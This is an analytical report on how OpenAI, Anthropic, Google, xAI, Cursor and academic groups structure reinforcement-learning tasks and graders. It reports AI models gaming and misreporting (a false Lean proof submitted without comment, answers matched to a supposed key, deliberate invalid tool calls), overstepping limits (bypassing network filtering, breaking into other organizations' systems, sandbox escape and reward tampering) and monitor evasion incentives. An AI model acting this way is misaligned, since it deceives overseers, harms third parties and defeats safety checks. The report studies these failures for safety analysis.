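The September incident gives the public a rare look at an individual training task. *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese article that draws on OpenAI's incident record, reports that the agent was searching for information about a person. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it got through a gap in the filtering and asked an outside chatbot questions.

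OpenAI hasn't disclosed the grader for that task. If the task had a known answer, it was a bounded search task of the kind that DeepSeek and Xiaomi generated by the tens of thousands. That would also help explain the detour, since a correct answer from a chatbot could earn full marks. We can't infer the proportion of bounded to open-ended tasks from one example. This one became public because an agent misbehaved on it, and agents may be more likely to look for outside help on searches than on coding.

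林 reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours after an alert had gone off and people had begun to investigate. In August OpenAI had said that its teams should pause suspicious activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

OpenAI then halted frontier training, strengthened the containment, and resumed on October 1. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says it has "removed live internet access for all frontier models during training". The models now use a stored copy of web pages, where they can still learn to browse, search and use applications. "Removed" implies that at least some frontier training had used the live internet, but OpenAI doesn't say how much or for what.

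According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, and OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) repeated the internet cutoff policy on November 18 and said the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards.

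A stored copy of the web suits questions with fixed answers. If an agent searching the live web has to name the head of a company, the correct answer may change between two attempts, and the grader will then mark a correct response wrong. With a stored copy, the agent has the same pages on every attempt, so a difference in score is more likely to reflect a difference in its work. The developer can also check in advance that the pages contain the answer.

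The copy also excludes some open-ended work, such as earning money from real customers, building an audience or entering a public contest like the NanoGPT speedrun. But an agent can still speed up a program, train a small model on stored data or run a simulated company offline, and none of these has a maximum score. The move offline is therefore weak evidence about whether the tasks OpenAI trained its agents on had one.

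### Penalties for cheating

OpenAI says more about how it changed its graders than about the tasks they score. In the August post, it describes improving its reward models to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour "across tasks and environments". The reward therefore doesn't depend only on tests and known answers, and a bug fix that passes every test may still lose points for how the agent produced it.

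The effect of such penalties depends on whether the score has a ceiling. Suppose one agent honestly makes a program four times as fast, while another tampers with the timer so that its program appears ten times as fast. The grader detects the tampering and deducts two points. If the score is capped at one point for a 2x speed-up, the honest agent gets 1 and the cheat gets −1. If the score is the speed-up itself, the honest agent gets 4 and the cheat gets 8, so training still favours cheating. A developer can avoid this by giving every detected cheat a score of zero, or by scaling the penalty with the score. OpenAI doesn't publish its formula.

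In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes a test of cheating in which it gave models very hard or impossible tasks in a simulated environment, where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, and Astra still solved some tasks legitimately. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several changes, from interventions in pre-training to "more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning". It made the changes together, so the contribution of grading is unknown. But this result makes it risky to infer the mix of training tasks from how often a model cheats, because a developer can apparently reduce cheating a great deal by means other than changing the tasks.

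OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. In industries such as aviation, a safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls the proposed requirement an aspiration for now.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommendations. Developers should have both agents and people review the training datasets, set graders to penalize exploits, and withhold a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that models don't learn to hide their intentions from the people and programs that monitor that reasoning. These measures suit training with many tasks and automatic scoring, the kind the open-weight reports describe. They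 apply equally to bug fixes and open-ended research problems, and a developer could follow all of them without recording what fraction of its tasks had a top score.

### The automated researcher

OpenAI has a clear motive to train its models on AI research. In a September 2026 post on research acceleration, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Practice on research tasks would naturally be part of training such a model, and the mention of research among the training tasks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max makes it more likely that OpenAI included it.

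That still doesn't show that OpenAI rewarded open-ended objectives. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. A well-defined task can have an answer that the developer can check. For example, an agent might have to find which of three learning rates gives a small model the lowest error, or reproduce a published result to within 1%. The developer can run the experiment beforehand and compare the agent's conclusion with its own result.

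A researcher who works without such direction has to decide what is worth trying and when to give up on it, and these decisions are harder to break into questions with answers. A score with no upper limit, such as the quality of the model the agent trains, looks more useful for this work. But OpenAI could also use rubrics for research plans, or rely on skills carrying over from math and coding. It describes the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture as general-purpose.

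Running time also gives developers a reason to split projects into smaller pieces. If one attempt at a research project takes an agent two days, a group of eight attempts takes 16 agent-days and yields one comparison for the model to learn from. If the developer cuts the project into 40 steps that take about an hour each, a group of eight attempts at one step takes about eight agent-hours, so the same 16 agent-days yield about 48 comparisons. The agent would get less practice at managing a whole project, so a developer might well add some complete projects towards the end of training. OpenAI's target was only 18 months away when it published the post, so it had reason to use whatever taught research fastest, whether that was short steps or whole projects.

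## Anthropic: what system cards and safety papers reveal about training tasks

Anthropic's descriptions of its training data are as general as OpenAI's, but it has published more about what went wrong during training. Its accounts of cheating, broken tasks and paused environments include details about tasks and graders that its ordinary descriptions leave out. Because these details come from failures, they are better evidence of which kinds of task Anthropic used than of how much it used each one.

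### General descriptions and a false theorem

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists training data sources, including public web pages, material from contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated. It also names some training methods, including human feedback and training on written principles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions only "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". Neither description names an RL task. The 2026 card says that Anthropic did not specifically train Opus 5 for cybersecurity tasks, and attributes the model's skill at them to general improvement.

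The 2025 card is more revealing in its review of how Opus 4 behaved during RL. In one training task, Anthropic asked the model to prove that for all real numbers x, y and z,

*6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))*

Opus 4 had to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so this was presumably a bounded task with a verifiable reward. But the statement it had to prove is false, because if all three numbers are −1, the left side is 18 and the right side is 0. Opus 4 worked this out in its reasoning, then submitted a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem. Anthropic says it posed the impossible task by accident.

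An impossible task does little harm under an algorithm like GRPO as long as every attempt fails, because equal scores give the model nothing to learn from. But if one attempt in a group of eight gets a passing score by cheating, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so the model can learn only to cheat. DeepSeek guarded against this by keeping a bug-fixing task only if a known fix passed the tests.

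### What Mythos 5's excuses reveal about its graders

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. To look for causes, it searched the RL records of several models for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model recognizes a constraint and then justifies bypassing it. The examples from Claude Mythos 5 give the most detailed public picture of Anthropic's training tasks. The table lists these examples and the theorem from Opus 4. Its classes are inferred.

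| Task | Model | Grader | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Opus 4 | Presumably Lean's proof checker | Bounded |
| Questions with a set answer | Mythos 5 | Apparently an answer key | Bounded |
| Programming | Mythos 5 | Apparently tests | Bounded |
| Editing a file in an application | Mythos 5 | Apparently the file's final state | Probably bounded |
| Buying tickets and filling in forms on mock websites | Mythos 5 | Not stated | Probably bounded |

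The word "apparently" is needed because some of this evidence is the model's own guess about its grader, which may be wrong. In one example, Mythos 5 force-quits a program and restarts it, which it considers technically a violation, because it thinks only the final state of the file will count. In another, it concludes that the correct answer is 7 but gives 6 because it thinks the answer key has 6. The examples also don't show how long the attempts were.

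None of these tasks looks open-ended, but the sample is a poor guide to the full mix of training tasks. Flagged attempts made up only about 2% of Mythos 5's attempts late in training. Anthropic sorted them by type of excuse, and 42.1% fell under "The tests won't check this", or roughly 0.8% of all attempts in that period. This was the most common excuse, perhaps because Anthropic used many tasks with tests, or because tests are easy to get around.

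Certain groups of computer-use tasks, in which the model operated applications and websites through their graphical interfaces, may have made up roughly 4% to 18% of Mythos 5's training attempts, based on two other figures from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated in about 0.025% of all attempts. These cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks, and within certain groups of them the rate was about 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late. Dividing the overall rate by each of these rates gives 4% (0.025 ÷ 0.65) and 18% (0.025 ÷ 0.14). The estimate assumes that nearly all the cases came from those groups and that Anthropic counted the behaviour in the same way for both figures. It excludes computer-use tasks outside those groups.

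The share for Mythos 5, whatever it was, may not hold for other models. Anthropic says that the mix of RL environments differed between models, and that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had a significantly different mix.

### A month-long freeze on changes

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the company's difficulty keeping flawed tasks out of training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned this in environments whose prompts did mention one, so some of Anthropic's tasks evidently included a statement that someone would look at the model's work.

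Mythos Preview had also been gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. This reward is harder to classify than a test or an answer key because Anthropic doesn't give the formula in the post. The reward had a ceiling if the grader checked only whether the model had admitted its mistakes, but if every added disclaimer raised the score, part of the objective was open-ended, even if the task itself was to fix a single bug.

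By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It had also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software, and required rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

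The 10% is a share of environments, so the share of tasks affected could have been much smaller or larger. But it shows that even Anthropic's own list of tasks would not have been a reliable record of what its models were learning, since models could earn the reward on some tasks without doing the work. Automatic checks didn't fully solve the problem, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

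### Training on environments that reward cheating

Anthropic has twice studied what happens when models learn to cheat in its environments, first in a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarize the training in that study as a sequence from pre-training to RL on coding tasks. Models that found ways to cheat on those tasks went on to behave badly in unrelated situations.

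"Production" here means the coding environments came from Anthropic's real training, so the study is direct evidence that Anthropic used coding tasks for RL and that models could cheat on at least some of them. These tasks were probably bounded, since coding tasks usually have tests that a solution either passes or fails. The study used selected environments, so it can't show how common such environments were. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran their own version of the study outside any developer's production training and released the code, so outsiders can inspect their tasks but not Anthropic's.

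For the second study, in 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments where either a model had already cheated during a real training run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. The model strongly pursued high scores and would do harm to get them. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic later reported that in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models Anthropic tested ever did.

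This gives some reason to doubt that bounded tasks are safer to train on. The post doesn't list the tasks in the 80 environments, but if they resembled the ones in the table above, most had a maximum score. A model could then have learned to break rules to raise its score while training mainly on bounded tasks. But the experiment doesn't compare bounded tasks with open-ended ones, so it can't show whether 80 flawed environments with no maximum score would have been worse. Anthropic also doesn't claim that cheating in training was the only cause of its real incidents.

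### Which environments Anthropic paused

After the incidents it disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic paused its "higher-risk" RL environments for pre-release models for several weeks. By August 31 most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused until people could review them, and others until the monitoring software was updated.

The main text of the post gives no criteria for "higher-risk". The best clue is the monitor Anthropic built during the pause, which resembles an evaluation monitor that detects when a model aggressively probes its surroundings, tries to escape from them, or unexpectedly gets internet access. So the label seems to refer to what an agent could reach or damage. Anthropic had reason to worry about this in training as well as in testing because, according to the Opus 5 card, Mythos Preview had exploited a way around network restrictions in some of its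 training environments.

The pause therefore implies that Anthropic's environments varied widely in how much access they gave the model. An agent that installs software and runs code has many opportunities to escape its environment, while a model that answers a math problem in one response has none. As with OpenAI's pauses, this difference in access doesn't show which tasks were bounded and which were open-ended, since a simulated shop with fixed rules and no outside connection could be lower-risk and still have no maximum score.

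Monitoring an RL run is more complicated than monitoring an evaluation because the model can learn from the monitor. If Anthropic gave every detected escape attempt a score of zero, attempts that probed the sandbox undetected would score higher, and training could favour stealth. Anthropic says in the post that it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but doesn't explain how. One possibility is to discard detected attempts rather than score them, as Z.ai did with attempts that took too long. In its September assessment, Anthropic says its real-time monitors now halt both evaluations and training runs when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

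### Tasks that reward giving up

A maximum score gives an agent no reason to stop while it is still failing. In the incidents Anthropic assessed, each model was looking for a "flag", a piece of secret information hidden in a target computer. Finding the flag would have completed the task, but individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in the testing software. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into another organization's system, and it stopped only when it ran out of tokens.

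Anthropic has built training tasks that give models an otherwise missing reason to stop. It describes taking an environment meant to teach a skill and adding a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible. The model earns the reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. For example, a model asked to update a customer database without write permission might earn full marks for reporting that it lacks permission. These are bounded tasks that a model completes most quickly by stopping.

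This was a change from the training of the Claude 4 models in 2025. Anthropic says the vast majority of alignment training then used ordinary chat conversations in which the model had no tools. The company now thinks such training was no longer enough once models worked as agents.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of a few environments that reward this kind of restraint and one without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable and partly because there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. The released version was also trained with a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, so the environments may not explain the whole difference in usability. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

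A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic started from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's RL and trained a new version with a broader set of these environments. A judge model then scored biased reasoning in simulated tests, from 1 for the best behaviour to 10 for the worst:

| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midway through RL | About 5.2 |
| Finished model, as released | About 4.1 |
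| Trained with more alignment environments | About 2.8 |

Anthropic doesn't give the number of alignment environments or their share of the training mix. But the result suggests that a developer can change how persistently a model pursues its tasks by adding a particular kind of bounded task. The ratio of bounded to open-ended tasks would not be enough to predict that persistence, because a bounded task can reward either finding a way past an obstacle or respecting it.

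### Code that can always run faster

The clearest open-ended objective Anthropic has described is a test. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A program can measure the speed-up, and the task has no target speed.

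| | Speed-up over the starting code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3x |
| Skilled human researcher, after 4–8 hours | 4x |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 52x |

Anthropic warns against reading much into the size of these numbers, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that spends most of its running time on one avoidable step would allow a huge speed-up. Comparing models is more informative, since they all start from the same code.

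Anthropic doesn't say in the article that it trains models on this task or similar ones. Like OpenAI with the NanoGPT speedrun, it has a reason not to train on the test itself, but it could easily write other programs for models to speed up and use those for RL. It had tasks of this general kind early on. The contents of the 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models list internal AI research evaluations on kernels, time-series forecasting and language-model training, which Anthropic used to assess the models' risks.

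The improvement from 3x to 52x isn't evidence of such training either. Claude was getting better at programming in general, and training with a capped reward in the CUDA Agent project also produced kernels far faster than the maximum reward required.

Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most "open-ended" coding work inside the company rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. It calls work "open-ended" when the problem has no clear specification and the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. In its example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to one obscure setting and confirm a fix. Although the cause was difficult to find, the task was bounded in the sense that matters for a reward, because it was done once the crashes stopped.

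The same is nearly true of a research project from April 2026 that Anthropic calls open-ended. Several Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

*score = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)*

The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would close half the gap and score 0.5. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%. That left little of the gap to close, although a method could in principle beat the ceiling.

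This project was also a demonstration, and Anthropic doesn't say in the article that it used the score as a training reward. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power, so running a group of eight full-size attempts for training would cost around $144,000. That is 60 times what Mechanize estimated a developer would spend on a typical task over the task's lifetime. If Anthropic trains on research of this kind, it probably uses much smaller projects.

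## Google and xAI: fewer details, and one use of real user sessions

Google describes the RL behind its Gemini models in one paragraph of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report. The company says it gave RL more computing power than before and focused on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". Google doesn't define a generative reward, but it presumably comes from a model that writes an assessment of each attempt before scoring it. The models also learned from environments "requiring multi-step actions and tool use", so by mid-2025 Google was training on at least some agent tasks, with both programs and models as graders. The paragraph gives no task counts or proportions.

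Google assembled varied engineering tasks for post-training, aimed at uses such as working across whole code repositories and building web and mobile apps. It also trained Gemini to call Google Search, read the results and search again. Most of this work normally ends with an answer or a deliverable, but Google doesn't explain how it graded any of the work or how much of the training was RL.

The longest task in the report was playing through the video game Pokémon Blue. An independent developer ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it wasn't part of training. The model finished the game in 813 hours, and then in 406.5 hours with a fixed setup. The game has an ending, so the task was bounded even though it took weeks.

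### One sentence in a model card

Google also publishes model cards, short documents on how it built and tested each model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, states that the model's RL techniques "can leverage multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". Theorem proving suggests bounded tasks, because a valid proof completes the task. "Problem-solving" could describe almost any task.

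Google used even more general wording eight months later, in a July 2026 summary of Gemini's training data that describes the post-training material as "different types of instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data" (Google, 2026). The Gemini 3 Pro card contains the same list. Both documents predate Gemini 4 Argon, whose card Google last updated on October 13, 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index.

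Google has some experience with open-ended objectives. It built AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a score, and some of its teams reportedly bought machine-learning environments. Neither fact shows what Gemini was rewarded for during RL training.

### xAI: how much RL, but not on what

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published more about the amount of RL it used than about the tasks. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), a launch post from July of that year, the company used a cluster of 200,000 graphics chips to run RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the computing power used previously.

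Outside accounts disagree about what grew tenfold. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, applies the increase to RL, comparing Grok 4's with Grok 3's. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, from DeepLearning.AI, applies it to the model's entire training. If Grok 3 had used, for example, 100 units of computing power for pre-training and 10 for RL, ten times the RL with the same pre-training would raise the total from 110 to 200, which is less than double. Palazzolo's reading therefore fits xAI's post better, unless pre-training also grew enormously.

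The stronger claim that RL used as much computing power as pre-training seems to rest on the launch presentation. Centific's *Grok 4 raises the AI benchmark imperfectly*, whose writer watched the livestream, makes this claim. The phrase "at pretraining scale" in xAI's written post is less precise and could mean half as much or twice as much. R&D World quotes the xAI researcher Tony Wu as saying at the launch, more vaguely still, that the company was "putting a lot of compute into reasoning and RL".

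xAI says it expanded its verifiable training data from mainly math and code "to many more domains", which it doesn't name. It also used RL to teach Grok 4 to run code, browse the web and search posts on X. A task can be verifiable whether or not there is a limit to how well an agent can do on it, so xAI's description doesn't show whether these tasks had such a limit.

xAI does report a result on an open-ended task. Grok 4 finished the Vending-Bench business simulation with an average of $4,694, against $844 for human participants. This was a test, and xAI doesn't say that it trained the model on anything similar. It did say that it planned to move beyond verifiable rewards in controlled domains to "complex real-world problems", again without giving examples.

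A year later xAI was working with Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that their first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in July 2026 and focused on coding, finance and legal work. SpaceX, whose AI business is now called SpaceXAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14. In an undated post, Musk wrote that one Grok base model had received "a lot of Cursor data" in supplementary training. He added that RL would begin a few days later, so the post doesn't show that xAI used Cursor's data for RL.

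### Learning when not to suggest anything

Cursor has published much more about its training, including how it turned the behaviour of real users into rewards. It first did this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

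*0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25*

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Training therefore teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 in the same situations and users would accept about 303. Users would get about as much help but reject about 487 suggestions instead of 700.

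### A new version every five hours

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of the model and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
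3. The trainer updates the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it if the results are good.

The main attraction of using real sessions is that Cursor doesn't have to simulate the programmer, which Jackson and colleagues say is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer. Federico Cassano, a Cursor researcher, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model sometimes works out that its environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward.

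Responses are harder to compare when they come from sessions with real users, though. A programmer normally sees only one attempt at each request, so a good response to a hard request may look worse than a mediocre response to an easy one. This probably adds to the noise that Jackson and colleagues report, and that noise forces them to use large batches.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reported modest gains. The agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the uncertainty in these figures.

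### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer began to make such calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the model succeeds 20% of the time, an attempt without invalid calls scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded one scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Any developer that discards attempts for something the model can control, as Z.ai did with slow ones, could create a similar way for the model to avoid penalties.

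Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. It couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor changed the reward to stabilize the rate of editing, which would otherwise have fallen steeply.

In both cases the model learned to do less work, whereas people usually worry that a model with an open-ended objective will do too much. Two examples can't show which problem is more common, but they show that training on real requests can teach a model to avoid the work it is asked to do.

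Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people who need working code will complain. This is true of failures that users notice, but an edit with a hidden security flaw might stay in the code for months and look like a success.

### Real requests, probably with a ceiling

| Training | How the grader computes the score | Ceiling | Length | Class |
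|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | Program records whether the user accepts | Acceptance, in the simplified formula | One suggestion | Bounded |
| Composer with real users | Software converts users' responses into a score | Not published | Feedback within an hour of a suggested edit | Probably bounded |
| Composer in simulation | Tests for some tasks, plus rewards for quality and behaviour | All tests pass, where there are tests | Up to hundreds of thousands of tokens | Mostly bounded |

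I inferred the classes. I think the live Composer reward is probably bounded because users bring requests that can be finished, such as fixing an error or adding a button. Once the user keeps the edit without complaint, the agent can get little more reward. But if the reward grows with the number of lines the user keeps, the agent could get more by writing more code than the request needs. A reward for keeping people in the editor as long as possible would be open-ended too, though Cursor doesn't describe using one.

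Longer tasks wouldn't necessarily change this. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, so users would judge complete results instead of single edits. That feedback would be less frequent but clearer. It would also come too late for the five-hour cycle, because Cursor would replace the version that started an eight-hour job before the job ended.

### Most of the practice is still simulated

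Cursor calls simulation the primary way of training models like Composer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL in environments that copy real Cursor sessions, with the same tools, on a mix of tasks that reflects the product's most common uses. A chart divides the tasks by category. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, so this breakdown should match what the model practised more closely than DeepSeek's counts do, although Cursor favoured harder tasks late in training.

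The main reward covers whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. Extra rewards and penalties cover things like communication and to-do lists that the agent leaves unfinished. Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort:

*penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))*

Here *x* combines tokens, tool calls and turns, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* at 1 and *q* at 0.5, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds 0.10. Unnecessary work on a one-line fix therefore raises the penalty noticeably, but an agent can keep working on a large fix with little added penalty per unit of effort. The penalty never stops rising, so extra work still has to bring enough benefit to outweigh what it adds.

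Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's internal benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model it started from. Cursor also pre-trained Kimi further on code, so RL doesn't account for the whole gain.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the next version. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working project without breaking the rest, and the model has to rebuild it until the tests pass. These tasks are bounded, and the model again found shortcuts, once recovering the description of a deleted function from a leftover cache file.

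A single final score also gives little information about individual mistakes in long attempts. An agent that calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of valid calls may still get nearly full marks. Cursor therefore inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act without the hint as it does with it.

### What each company discloses

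| Question | Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro | xAI, Grok 4 | Cursor, Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which domains? | Reasoning, theorem proving, tool use | Math, code, search, unnamed others | Software engineering |
| How many tasks? | No count | No count | Shares by category; 25 times as many synthetic tasks in 2.5 as in 2 |
| Which graders? | Programs and models | Verifiable rewards | Tests, rewards for quality and behaviour, users' responses |
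| How long were training attempts? | No figure | No figure | Up to hundreds of thousands of tokens |

The missing figures for Google and xAI aren't evidence of either bounded or open-ended tasks. A company might omit its task counts because its tasks are ordinary bug fixes that it sees no reason to list, or because they are unusual research tasks that it doesn't want competitors to copy.

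## Published attempts to train on long tasks and on scores without a ceiling

Researchers who publish their training methods usually describe individual tasks in far more detail than the large developers do. Several papers from 2026 cover training on long tasks, and nearly all of those tasks have an end. RL on a score with no maximum is harder to find outside work on GPU kernels. Some of the best-known scores of this kind are used to test models or to guide searches that leave the model unchanged.

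### Tasks that take an agent twelve minutes

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, reports how long Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, working as an agent, took on tasks from public training collections. The time was measured from the agent's first action to its last step. The researchers sampled 100 tasks from each collection, including their own, TEV-GYM. The success rate for TEV-GYM comes from a separate sample of 92.

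| Collection | Tasks | Median agent time | Solved in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 3,300 | 0.5 minutes | 83% |
| SETA | 4,500 | 1.2 minutes | 80% |
| TMAX-15K | 14,600 | 1.3 minutes | 74% |
| CLI-Gym | 1,700 | 1.9 minutes | 69% |
| SWE-Smith | 50,100 | 2.0 minutes | 47% |
| TEV-GYM | 1,170 | 12.4 minutes | 29% |

The agent had at most 60 turns on the older collections but up to 300 tool calls and two hours on TEV-GYM, where it also worked through different software. The 60-turn limit can't explain the sixfold gap, because it cut off at most 13% of the attempts on any collection, and those had already run longer than that collection's median. The different software may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

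Twelve minutes is only relatively long. Hu and colleagues describe long-horizon work as lasting hours to days, and no attempt at their own tasks reached the two-hour limit. A fast model might do in 12 minutes what takes a person most of a day, but they don't estimate how long these tasks would take a person. In training, they allowed 64 tool calls and about 65,000 tokens per attempt, roughly half of what the CUDA Agent project allowed for writing a single kernel.

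### Longer training tasks already existed

Hu and colleagues also write that no training set of long tasks existed before theirs. They argue that large collections held short tasks, while long tasks appeared only in small, handmade tests.

That claim is too strong. Eight months earlier, *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had described training on thousands of tasks in which an agent reproduces a research paper, which can take more than 12 hours. *TEV* doesn't cite it. Two other papers are about as recent as *TEV*, so its authors may not have known of them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents TerminalHorizon, a system that built 1,535 command-line tasks. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (Tencent and Fudan University, 2026) presents WorkForge, which built 16,665 office tasks, such as marking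 a class's answers and preparing explanations for the most common errors.

| Collection | Length reported | How the model learned | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEV-GYM | Median of 12.4 minutes | RL | Every file is correct |
| KLong | Attempts cut off at 2, 4 or 6 hours | Imitation, then RL | Every criterion in a rubric |
| TerminalHorizon | Average of 52.8 turns | Imitation | Every completion check |
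| WorkForge | Average of 31.8 steps and 76,485 tokens | Imitation | Every check, and top marks from a judge |

All four collections consist of bounded tasks, though for KLong this is an inference from its rubrics.

Zou and colleagues also compared task length, but they counted a DeepSeek agent's turns instead of minutes. The three older collections that both papers cover come out in the same order: Endless Terminals (3.9 turns on average), TMAX (9.7) and CLI-Gym (15.6). TerminalHorizon's median was 40 turns, and Gemini's median on TEV-GYM was 41 tool calls. These medians come from different agents and are only roughly comparable, but tasks in TerminalHorizon and TEV-GYM seem similar in length.

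*TEV* makes a narrower, better-supported claim that TEV-GYM is the first long-horizon training set with verifiable rewards for progress along the way. KLong relies on a judge model, and the other two collections score only the finished work. *KLong* describes its agent as open-source, but that doesn't necessarily mean outsiders can download its training tasks.

### Why long tasks train badly under a pass mark

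The simplest way to grade a long task is to check the result and score it 1 or 0. GRPO takes a group of attempts, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

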